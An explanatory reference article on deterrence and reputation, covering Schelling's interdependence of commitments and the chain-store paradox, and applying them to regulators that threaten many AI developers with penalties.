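# Reputation and the interdependence of commitments when one deterrer faces many challengers

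## Threats, credibility and the many developers of AI

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by threatening to punish it. The deterrer makes the threat, and the challenger is the party that might commit the act. Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American strategists wanted to know what would keep the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that fines companies, or to a chain of shops that cuts its prices whenever a rival opens nearby.

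A deterrer often has more than one possible challenger, and while it deals with one, the others can watch as onlookers. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that backing down to one challenger invites challenges from the rest. Political scientists later disputed this, and others have since revived part of his argument. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several governments have begun to threaten many developers with penalties.

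### How a threat deters

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes. Whether the pledge works depends on a comparison the opponent makes. Take a developer that could earn an extra $10 million by releasing a model without a safety test that the law requires, where the penalty for doing so is $40 million. If the developer keeps its earnings either way and cares only about money, it should refrain when

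chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain

which here means a chance above 25%. Suppose the developer believes that the regulator would notice the missing test half the time, and would go on to punish two in five of the cases it noticed. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The expected loss is $8 million, and the developer goes ahead. If it came to believe that the regulator punished three in five, the chance would rise to 30% and the expected loss to $12 million, and it would refrain. (A penalty that also took away the $10 million would lower the threshold from 25% to 20%, which would leave the first developer exactly undecided.)

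The two cases differed in credibility, which is how likely others think it is that the deterrer will carry out a particular threat. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) reduces the classical theory to two decisions, in which the challenger chooses whether to attack and the defender chooses whether to fight back. Because the challenger moves first, it has to estimate how likely the defender is to resist, and the higher that estimate, the more credible the defender's threat.

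A fully credible threat can still fail to deter if the penalty is too small. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced AI models, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A company just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. Even if the company were certain to be fined, the fine alone would not deter a first violation worth more than $1 million to it, though bad publicity and lawsuits might.

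Threats are hard to make credible because punishing someone also burdens the deterrer. As Slantchev points out, a threat burdens its maker only when it fails, since an opponent who complies does not have to be punished. The regulator in the example would have to pay investigators and lawyers, and perhaps fight an appeal, after the untested model was already on the market. It may decide that the case is not worth the trouble. A bluff is a threat that its maker would not carry out if someone defied it, and defying it is known as calling the bluff. Until someone does, outsiders can't tell a bluff from a sincere threat.

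Strictly, deterrence covers only threats meant to keep things as they are. A threat meant to make someone act is compellence, and it needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can stall forever. Governments use both on AI companies. A ban on selling certain chips abroad is deterrence. The White House's SI Force used something closer to compellence in late 2026, when it gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

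### Resolve, reputation and capability

People often use "credibility" for several things, and a deterrer can have one without the others. Resolve is how much loss or risk a party will accept to get its way on an issue. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, define a state's resolve as the extent to which it will risk war for its objectives. They trace it to how much the state values what is at stake and how much it minds the losses from fighting. A regulator is more likely to risk court battles, lost exports or angry legislators. A deterrer knows its own resolve far better than anyone else does, and that resolve can vary from one issue to the next. Capability is the means to carry out the threat, such as ships, inspectors or legal powers.

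In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define a reputation as any belief others hold about an actor's lasting traits or tendencies, based on its past actions. A reputation for resolve is then a belief that the actor is unlikely to back down in a certain class of disputes. They note that observers may disagree, so one state can have several reputations for the same trait, and they advise writers to specify what a reputation is for and who holds it.

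The Falklands War shows that a state's reputation for resolve can differ from its actual resolve. Argentina had sought the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, for decades before it invaded them in 1982. Its military government was confident that Britain would not fight. The foreign minister, Costa Mendez, believed that Britain had preferred deals to force since the Suez crisis of 1956 and had recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. Britain therefore had a reputation for weak resolve, at least over colonies, and a British threat to defend the islands had little credibility in Buenos Aires. But Britain's actual resolve was high. It sent a naval task force and retook the islands, which showed that it also had the capability. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the case to argue that past conduct has its effect before a crisis begins.

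That point rests on a distinction between two stages of deterrence. General deterrence prevents challenges from arising, while immediate deterrence tries to stop a challenge that is already under way. Morgan (2009), in *General deterrence*, describes the general kind as a situation in which one side would consider attacking if a good occasion arose, but the other keeps forces and issues warnings, so the first never gets beyond preliminary thoughts. Britain's general deterrence failed in 1982, and the surprise invasion left little room for immediate deterrence.

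Among AI firms, general deterrence works when a chip distributor never seriously considers a forbidden sale. Immediate deterrence works when the distributor has taken the order but cancels it because of an official warning. Immediate deterrence is easier to observe because it leaves a warning and a cancelled order. General deterrence leaves almost no evidence, so a law that deters perfectly may look unnecessary.

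### Who threatens whom

The oldest deterrer in this field is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Regulators of the models themselves are newer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers three US states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. The other two states' laws follow the pattern of California's SB 53, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a way to learn about the risks while holding companies to account. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models.

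Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would each set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws. Passing one would therefore add a federal regulator and leave the state regulators in place.

States also try to deter one another. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, they would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Theft is a more ordinary problem. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank the most important tasks in securing AI systems, and a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage came first. They observe that the United States has not said what it would do if another government stole a leading model or attacked the computers that run it, so an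 adversary might reasonably judge the risk acceptable. The same government can thus try to deter its own companies and foreign spies while a rival state sees it as a challenger.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that any international agreement to restrain AI would need credible deterrence, in the extreme case by military force, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. He also sees reason for optimism, because leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule on others.

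The possible challengers fall into layers, with chip makers and sellers at the bottom, and only a few of these firms matter. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, many of them owned by cloud firms that rent out the capacity. A deterrer that cannot watch every developer may be able to watch their suppliers, though this has limits. In December 2026, for example, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had allegedly reached China through one of its customers.

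### How many developers, and how far apart

The developers sit above the suppliers, and counting them takes some judgement. Developers of closed models let customers use the models only through the company's own servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 alone, by developers including Arcee AI, MiniMax, Ant Group and Cohere.

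The leading AI models have similar scores. In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Moonshot published the weights of its model on November 4.

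The gap in time can be more useful to a deterrer than the gap in points, because it shows roughly how long only a few developers have a dangerous ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases; Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. The true gap is wider if laboratories reached the same scores earlier with private models, as they may have.

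Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. However, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. These averages may not be the right measure for a deterrer worried about one particular ability, such as designing a weapon.

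A fair count for late 2026 might be three or four developers at the front, two more (Moonshot and Amazon) within about six months of it, and perhaps ten others that train and release their own models. The last figure is uncertain because it depends on whether developers of small models count, and the ten designs of early 2026 ranged from 3 billion to a trillion parameters. Even so, the total is closer to fifteen than two. It also means that several other developers may be able to cross a line in less than a year that only the leaders can cross today.

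Timing matters more when a model's weights are open, because no penalty on the developer can bring the model back once thousands of people have downloaded it. Barnett points out that a model which took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on a cluster of only a few. A threat therefore has to deter such a release before it happens, though a later punishment can still affect the next release, by the same developer or another.

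### What changes with many challengers

In the classic picture of the Cold War, each superpower had one opponent that mattered more than all the rest, though allies and smaller states were also watching. By contrast, when a regulator fines one AI developer out of fifteen, the other fourteen may draw conclusions, and not necessarily the same ones. A developer with good lawyers may notice that the fine was small, while another may notice only that the regulator acted. Dafoe and colleagues stress that reputations belong to observers, so the regulator may come away from a single case with several reputations.

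The challengers also have unequal stakes. Suppose two developers each see a 50% chance of a $40 million penalty, an expected loss of $20 million. That is enough to stop the one that would gain $10 million from the violation, but not the one that would gain $60 million. A fixed fine matters less to a large company than to a small one, and New York's law does not apply to developers below its revenue threshold. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has reason to fear an American penalty only to the extent that it has American customers, suppliers or investors to lose. A deterrer facing one opponent can try to fit its threat to that opponent, but a single published penalty for fifteen will be too weak for some and more than enough for others.

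Finally, there are several deterrers, each with its own record. BIS has decades of cases. New York's law takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it, and developers have to guess at its resolve. They might look to California's conduct, New York's treatment of banks, or what Washington does about chips, though none of these is obviously a good guide. A regulator's reputation may therefore depend partly on how lenient or tough other regulators have been.

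In the first example, developers believe that the regulator punishes two in five violations. If it takes one developer to court, at some expense, and wins, the others may come to believe that it punishes three in five. Those with $10 million to gain will then drop their plans. But if they decide that the punished firm was careless, unpopular or unlike themselves, their estimate will stay at two in five and they will go ahead. Whether punishing one developer changes what the others do therefore depends on what they infer from the case.

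## Schelling's argument that every threat is tied to the others

Thomas Schelling thought that onlookers infer a great deal from a single case. He gave his reasons in "The Interdependence of Commitments", a short section of "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). By then the United States had promised to defend places all over the world, including some it cared little about for their own sake. Schelling explained that it did this because its threats depended on one another. If it failed to react in one place, the Soviet Union would not believe that it would react in the next.

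Schelling started from the problem that some threats are believable on their own and others are not. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A government can make a doubtful threat more believable by staking its reputation on it, so that backing down would hurt the government more than losing the place alone. This works only if backing down would in fact damage its reputation. Interdependence may therefore force a deterrer to fight over things it does not want, but it also gives the deterrer a way to make threats credible.

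### Four premises

Schelling did not list his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Onlookers observe how the deterrer responds to a challenge.
2. They treat the response as evidence about the deterrer, and not just about that dispute.
3. They expect similar conduct from it in other disputes.
4. They act on that expectation, so some of them challenge when they would otherwise have held back.

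Suppose a regulator quietly drops its case against an AI developer that skipped a safety test. Other developers may never hear of it. If they do, they may attribute it to weak evidence in that case and learn nothing about the regulator. Or they may decide that the regulator is lenient with small firms, which would not lead a large firm to expect leniency. And a firm that does expect leniency may not want to skip the test anyway. If each of these four premises held for 80% of the developers for which the previous ones held, all four would hold for only 41% of developers.

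In his best-known illustration, which is deliberately fanciful, Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California. He argued that the United States could not then persuade Soviet leaders that Oregon, Florida or Maine was out of reach, because whatever principle gave them California would give them the rest. It would also have trouble convincing them that it would make a stand at the Mississippi, though he thought the river slightly more believable than most other lines. If they then tried to take Texas and met the full force of the American military, they could fairly complain that the United States had virtually told them they could have it.

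The complaint about Texas shows that a concession can change what others believe a country will defend, as well as make it look weak. Soviet leaders might think the Americans as brave as ever and still conclude that they would no longer fight for Texas. Similarly, developers who see a regulator overlook a missing test may think the regulator is timid, or they may think the rule does not cover that sort of model. A clear statement from the regulator could correct a mistake about the rule, but it would do little to change a reputation for timidity.

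### Berlin, Quemoy and India

West Berlin lay inside communist East Germany, and the 7,000 American troops there could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling wrote that they could die, in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. The American commitment was credible because the United States had no graceful way out of it. The commitment to the city as a whole was much vaguer. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers were able to interpret their obligations as not requiring force, and they chose to do so. Schelling still thought the episode did them some harm, because people had expected them to act.

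Quemoy is a small island off the coast of mainland China. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept it after they fled to Formosa (now Taiwan), and pressure from Communist China led to crises over it in 1955 and 1958. The United States might have preferred the island to fall in 1949. But once it was in dispute, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles held that the United States could not give it up under duress, and Chiang strengthened the commitment by moving many of his best troops there. The island was worth defending almost entirely because of what others would infer from its loss. Schelling remarked that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. The Nationalists would have lost the same ground as in an evacuation, but nobody would have learned anything about American resolve.

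The United States had no treaty with India and at most a slight commitment to help when China attacked in the autumn of 1962, yet Schelling suggested that it might be almost as committed as if it had signed one. It could not let the Soviet Union or China learn by experience that they could seize large territories safely. Helping India would restrain China, reassure other Asian governments, and preserve confidence in American protection as far away as Europe. The pledge was general and not owed to the Indians in particular. Schelling compared the United States to a policeman stopping an assault, where any benefit to the victim may be incidental.

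All three cases illustrate how Americans reasoned, or how Schelling thought they should, but they contain little evidence of what Soviet or Chinese leaders inferred. Many people, for example, blamed the outbreak of the Korean War on a speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson had left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Schelling acknowledged that he knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced anyone on the communist side.

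### Limits that Schelling set

Schelling wrote that the reputation that mattered most was the one the United States had with Soviet and Chinese leaders. It would be bad if Europeans, Latin Americans or other Asians thought Americans cowardly, but far worse if the Soviets did. So in his central case, the onlooker is also the next challenger, but the place changes. This makes the first premise easy to satisfy, because Soviet leaders would almost certainly notice how their own crisis had ended. A regulator facing fifteen AI developers has a harder task, because it needs the other fourteen to notice a case that does not involve them.

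Schelling gave some attention to third parties. He described how Rome failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, then asked another Spanish people, the Volciani, to side with it. They told the Romans to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. Schelling also wrote that inflicting heavy losses on a conqueror could deter a repetition "by the same opponent or anyone else".

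Schelling also saw a limit on the number of pledges a nation could make. He saw Congress's 1955 resolution on the defence of Formosa as a public ceremony for making backing down unbearable. He warned that doing the same for every small piece of the world would "cheapen the currency", because a nation can be exceptionally concerned about only so many things. A regulator that declares every paperwork rule a red line would have the same problem.

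A deterrer also cannot decide by itself what it is committed to. Schelling thought that no number of treaties with Pakistan would make Soviet leaders identify the United States with Pakistan as closely as with Britain. Whether the United States was committed to a place depended partly on what Soviet leaders expected it to do. The same was true of Soviet commitments. By talking for years as if China were part of a single Soviet bloc, Western governments had helped to convince everyone that an attack on China would bring in the Soviet Union, which gave Moscow a credible threat it had done little to establish.

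Deterrers can sometimes loosen a commitment, though they usually lose something by doing so. In September 1962 the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would start a war. When President Kennedy blockaded the island in October, he presented the crisis as a dispute with the Soviet Union about Soviet missiles. In its reply, the Soviet government treated the crisis as an American offence against Cuba and called the blockade piracy rather than war. Schelling read this as the Soviets' attempt to dismantle a commitment they no longer wanted to honour.

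### Korea and Vietnam

Schelling applied the argument to Korea. *Selling Schelling Short* (Mitton, 2015) quotes another passage from *Arms and Influence*, in which Schelling says that 30,000 Americans died in Korea to save face for the United States, rather than to save South Korea for its people, and that it was worth it. By face he meant other governments' expectations about how the United States would act, not pride or honour.

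John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, put numbers on the same idea in his draft *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (March 1965). He gave 70% of the US aim in Vietnam to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, 20% to keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to a better life for the South Vietnamese. He added that the aim was not to help a friend.

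McNaughton did not think everything depended on winning. He wanted the United States to come out looking like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and been bloodied, even if the patient died. He also planned for failure, in which case officials could publicise how unusual South Vietnam was, with its long borders, its lack of a national tradition and the mess the French had left behind. This challenged the third premise, because onlookers who thought the case unique would have less reason to expect the United States to act the same way elsewhere. If the plan had worked, the United States might have protected much of its reputation without a larger war. But McNaughton judged that negotiating an exit at that point would very probably end in humiliation.

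His superiors disagreed about how much was at stake. In *Paper by Secretary of State Rusk* (July 1, 1965), Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the integrity of the American commitment the main pillar of peace in the world. If it became unreliable, he wrote, the communist world would draw conclusions leading to America's ruin and almost certainly to a catastrophic war. His deputy, George Ball, argued for a settlement in *A Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* (1965). Ball thought officials had greatly exaggerated the damage a compromise would do to American credibility and prestige, provided that the United States accepted it before sending large forces into combat. In another passage, reproduced in *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, he called South Vietnam a lost cause and an ideal occasion for a tactical withdrawal. Ball accepted that a retreat would do some damage, but he and Rusk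 disagreed about how much, and neither had much evidence about what Moscow or Beijing would conclude.

Schelling's responsibility for any of this is hard to judge. McNaughton was his protégé, but Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, notes that declassified records show President Johnson thinking in cruder terms. The administration limited the bombing of North Vietnam mainly because it feared Chinese intervention and foreign criticism. Johnson and Nixon both said in speeches that nobody would trust American promises or threats if the country abandoned the war. Jervis cautions against reading such statements as support for the theory, since Schelling may have persuaded the leaders who made them. Leaders can also be sincere in believing that onlookers draw lessons and still be mistaken.

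### Dominoes and moral promises

Schelling's argument makes different predictions from the domino theory, although people often confuse the two. The domino theory held that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. In *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964), American officials predicted that the loss of South Vietnam would make even the Philippines shaky and increase the threat to India, Australia and Japan. They thought this would probably have been true even if the United States had never become heavily involved. Its involvement added a separate danger, because the rest of the world now saw the war as a test of whether America could help a nation resist a communist insurgency.

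Only that added danger comes from the interdependence of commitments. It depends on what the United States had led others to expect, and it could appear in Berlin as easily as in Bangkok. McNaughton also kept the two apart, in a list reproduced in the course handout *American Goals* (2017) that gives protecting the country's reputation and avoiding a domino effect as separate aims. Mitton argues instead that the domino theory made sense only if commitments were completely interdependent. The officials' claim about what would have happened without American involvement counts against this, at least for South Vietnam's neighbours. An AI regulator can face both kinds of spread. When a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, rivals can copy the methods whether or not anyone had threatened the developer. If the regulator had made a threat and fails to carry it out, rivals may also come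 to expect leniency.

Schelling's reason for carrying out a threat also differs from the moral reason for keeping one's word. Fileva (2012), in a review of Schelling's *Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, describes a tradition from Plato through Kant in which someone who breaks a commitment fails as a moral being. Hobbes thought people should keep commitments out of self-interest, when a strong enough power would make breaking them imprudent. For Schelling, the purpose of a commitment is to influence what other people expect, and so what they do.

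Fileva illustrates the difference with a man who promises to bring home a newspaper so that his unwell partner can stay indoors. She thinks he is absent-minded and goes out to buy one herself, but he remembers. He kept his promise, but it failed strategically because she didn't believe he would keep it. The same reasoning implies that a threat everyone believed succeeded even if its maker was bluffing. It also implies that a deterrer has no reputational reason to punish when nobody will ever learn what it did, although a duty to keep its word would still apply.

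### Whether critics misread Schelling

In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war a red line. A year later Syrian forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin gas near Damascus, and commentators argued over whether the United States had to respond to protect its credibility. Several opponents of air strikes cited the political scientists Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, whose studies had found little evidence that past conduct determines whether others believe a threat. Mitton replied that these studies had refuted a claim Schelling never made, that a state's past behaviour largely settles the credibility of its next threat. Paul Huth had called this the "strong-interdependence-of-commitments" position.

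Mitton has good evidence that Schelling's view was weaker than this. Schelling wrote that the value of face was not absolute and that it was not worth preserving on every occasion. Mitton also argues that the sweeping lines about Soviet expectations describe one particular rivalry, and that the general theory is in Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). There Schelling discusses a union that bargains with many employers while a firm deals with only that union. Only the union can plausibly say that a concession would hurt it in other negotiations. Schelling treats two parties who will keep meeting as a special case, in which each can say that yielding now would weaken it with the same opponent later. The Cold War was such a case, and Mitton concludes that reputation matters most in these cases. He allows that reputation may also carry over to other opponents in similar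 crises, but rejects the idea that American conduct in Syria determined American credibility in Ukraine.

Mitton's reading is less convincing on how widely the lessons spread. Schelling wrote that the California principle was at work all over the world, and he thought that helping India would preserve confidence in Europe. He seems to have believed that inferences spread far, but not that they outweigh everything else. Mitton also acknowledges that officials such as Rusk held the strong version, whatever Schelling meant. So a finding against it is still useful to anyone advising a government.

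The union is a closer model than the Cold War for an AI regulator. A regulator that oversees fifteen developers can tell one of them that if it is lenient, the other fourteen will ask for the same treatment. But a large developer that also answers to California, New York and Brussels can reply that if it gives in, those regulators will ask for the same concession.

### An accounting rule

Schelling held that reputation is worth some cost but not any cost, and he gave no formula for comparing the two. The following rule is this reference's own device for doing so. A deterrer should punish when

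c < s + the sum, over all onlookers j, of (drop in j's chance of challenging) × (loss if j challenges)

Here c is what punishing costs the deterrer, and s is the stake, meaning what punishment would achieve in the case even if nobody were watching. The drop is how much punishing, rather than letting the case pass, lowers j's chance of challenging. Costs, stakes and losses must all be in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

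Suppose that c is 10, s is 4 and the deterrer would lose 5 from each further challenge. Punishing loses 6 on the case alone, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected number of challenges from onlookers by more than 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. With 20 onlookers, the deterrer breaks even if each one's probability of challenging drops by an average of 6 percentage points, for example from 30% to 24%. With two onlookers, the break-even drop is 60 points each, for example from 80% to 20%. With only one, it would be 120 points, which is impossible, so the deterrer should let the case pass.

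The average can mislead because onlookers may not all change their behavior by the same small amount. In the earlier example, developers with $10 million to gain dropped their plans completely, while those with more to gain might not have changed theirs at all. If one onlooker gives up a violation it was certain to commit, the deterrer saves 5, which is not enough to justify punishing. If two do, the deterrer saves 10, and punishing is worthwhile even if the other eighteen ignore the case.

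The Cold War cases fit the rule if the sum covers future occasions with the same adversary. For Quemoy, s was close to zero, so the decision depended almost entirely on the sum. McNaughton's weights assigned 70% of the American aim to the sum and 30% to s. In these terms, Ball thought his colleagues had overestimated the sum.

Having more onlookers reduces the drop each must show, but it doesn't make any of them more likely to show it. The deterrer has to estimate the drops, and some may be negative, as when a developer responds to another's punishment by hiding its own violations or moving abroad. The rule also adds up losses as if they were independent. If two developers publish the weights of equally dangerous models, the second release may do little further harm. One onlooker's violation may also encourage another's, which would make the true loss larger than the sum.

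The rule ignores fairness. A deterrer could satisfy it by punishing a firm that had done nothing wrong, which would teach the others that complying does not protect them. The rule also ignores enforcement capacity, unless c includes the cases that investigators had to drop to pursue this one. Finally, it treats c as fixed, although much of Schelling's advice is about arranging matters beforehand so that backing down is worse than fighting.

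Finally, the rule assumes that there are future challenges to prevent. As fewer remain, the sum shrinks, until only s is left in the last case. With a cost of 10 and a stake of 4, the deterrer would not carry out the threat against the last challenger, and a challenger who knew those figures could predict this.

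## The chain-store paradox and models of reputation

If the last challenger can predict that the deterrer will not punish it, it will go ahead whatever happened earlier. Punishing the second-to-last challenger is worthwhile only if it changes what the last one does, so the second-to-last challenger can predict that it will not be punished either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten built a game around this problem in *The chain store paradox* (1974), which he published as a journal article in 1978.

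### Twenty towns

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town one local business could open a rival shop. The 20 businesses decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened before its turn. If a business enters, the store can share the market with it or start a price war. The store is the deterrer, and each business is an onlooker until its turn comes. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs for each town:

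| What happens | Entrant gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant comes in, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, store fights | 0 | 0 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. If the entrant in town 20 comes in, the store gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting. There are no later entrants to deter, so it shares. The entrant expects this and comes in, since it gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out. In town 19 the store would fight only to keep the last entrant out, but the last entrant will come in regardless. So the store also shares in town 19, and by the same argument in town 18 and every town before it. All 20 businesses enter, the store never fights, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

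Selten accepted the logic but did not believe the conclusion. Under the alternative, which he called deterrence theory, the store fights early entrants to scare off later ones. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his statement that he would follow it himself if he were the store. In his experience, mathematically trained people agree that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

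A calculation in Trockel (1986), *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, shows why they might refuse. Suppose the first seven businesses enter and the store fights all of them, earning nothing. If the next nine then stay out, the store earns 9 × 5 = 45, which is already more than the 40 it would get by sharing everywhere, and it still has four towns to go.

The induction also leads to an odd conclusion about what entrants should do. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, imagines a game with 1,000 entrants in which the first 100 have all come in and the store has fought every one. According to the induction, entrant 101 should still come in and expect to share the market, although that prediction has failed 100 times in a row.

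Selten's own explanation was psychological. The abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* describes the store as a convenient story, not a model of any real situation, and suggests that a theory of limited rationality is needed to explain how people would play. Rosenthal suggested, more simply, that no entrant can be completely sure that the store will choose its more profitable option. If the last entrant sees even a small risk of a fight, it is slightly less willing to enter. Fighting in town 19 then has some chance of being profitable, which makes a fight there more likely, so the 19th entrant faces a greater risk than the 20th. The effect can grow quickly as we work back towards the first town, until most entrants stay out.

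### A small doubt about the store

The answer that most economists now use comes from two papers published together in 1982, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Both keep every player fully rational but change what the entrants know. In Selten's game, it is common knowledge that the store does better by sharing, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The 1982 papers allow a small doubt about this.

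In Kreps and Wilson's version, the doubt is about what the store wants. A weak store loses money by fighting, as in Selten's game. A tough store actually prefers a price war to sharing. The store knows which it is and the entrants do not. The payoffs in each market are:

| What happens | Entrant gets | Weak store gets | Tough store gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant comes in, store shares | b | 0 | −1 |
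| Entrant comes in, store fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here b is between 0 and 1, and a is greater than 1, so the store gains more by keeping one entrant out than it loses in a fight. An entrant's expected gain from entering is b minus the chance of a fight, so it enters if it thinks that chance is below b. The developer in the earlier example, who could gain $10 million but risks a $40 million penalty, makes the same comparison, with b equal to 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

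With one market left, a weak store will share it, so the chance of a fight is the chance that the store is tough. The last entrant stays out if it puts that chance above b.

With two markets left, a weak store has one more entrant to deter after the current one. Suppose that p, the current belief that the store is tough, is below b. A weak store can't have a policy of always fighting, because tough and weak stores would then behave alike and the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight. It would enter anyway, and the weak store would have gained nothing by fighting. A weak store can't have a policy of never fighting either, because a fight would then prove that the store was tough and keep the last entrant out, which would give a weak store a reason to fight.

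In the only stable outcome, a weak store fights some of the time, just often enough that the belief after a fight rises to exactly b, which leaves the last entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p divided by the overall chance of a fight, counting both kinds of store. It equals b when the overall chance is p ÷ b. The second-to-last entrant stays out if that chance is greater than b, which means p is greater than b².

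Each extra market multiplies the threshold by b again. With n markets left, a fight has to lift the belief to b to the power n − 1, which is the threshold for the next entrant. The overall chance of a fight is then p divided by that threshold, and an entrant stays out when

p > b^n

Since b is less than 1, the threshold shrinks rapidly as n grows, so a very small suspicion is enough to keep entrants out when many markets remain.

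### One hundred markets

Suppose b = 1/2, there are 100 markets, and the store initially has a 1% chance of being tough. With seven markets left, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%. The 1% belief is above this, so that entrant and all earlier ones stay out. With six left, the threshold is 1/64, or about 1.6%, which is above 1%. The first 94 entrants therefore stay out, and entry becomes possible only in the last six markets.

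Each of the 94 still believes with 99% confidence that the store is weak. They stay out because a weak store would fight too, to protect its reputation. It would certainly fight any of the first 93, and the overall chance of a fight with the 94th is 64%, which is still above one half. The store therefore deters all 94 without ever fighting, so nobody learns anything about it, and the 95th entrant still sees a 1% chance that it is tough.

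The 95th entrant comes in. The overall chance of a fight is now only 32%. Imagine 10,000 such stores, of which 100 are tough and 9,900 are weak. All of the tough stores fight, along with about 3,100 of the weak ones. Of the 3,200 stores that fight, 100 are tough, so after seeing a fight, the other entrants raise their estimate of the chance that the store is tough to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. If the store shares instead, it reveals that it is weak, and all the remaining entrants come in.

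The next table follows a store that meets an entrant in each of the last six markets and fights every time.

| Markets left | Belief that the store is tough | Overall chance of a fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 32% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

From the 96th entrant on, each fight doubles the belief that the store is tough and leaves the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. That entrant stays out with probability 1/a. If a is 2, a weak store loses 1 by fighting and has a 50% chance of gaining 2, so it breaks even on average and is willing to fight on some occasions and share on others. A weak store has about a 1% chance of fighting five times in a row. By the last market, weak stores that have always fought are about as common as tough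 stores, so the belief that the store is tough has reached 50%.

It may seem implausible that companies decide at random whether to fight price wars. Milgrom and Roberts avoided this assumption by giving each store its own private cost of fighting and each entrant its own private alternatives. Every firm then has a definite best choice, but its behaviour looks random to the others because they don't know its costs or alternatives. Milgrom and Roberts also changed what entrants are unsure about. All stores lose money on a fight, but entrants allow a small chance that this one follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing the market. The results are much the same. As the chance of a fixed rule shrinks towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the probability that the threat deters an entrant does not fall to zero.

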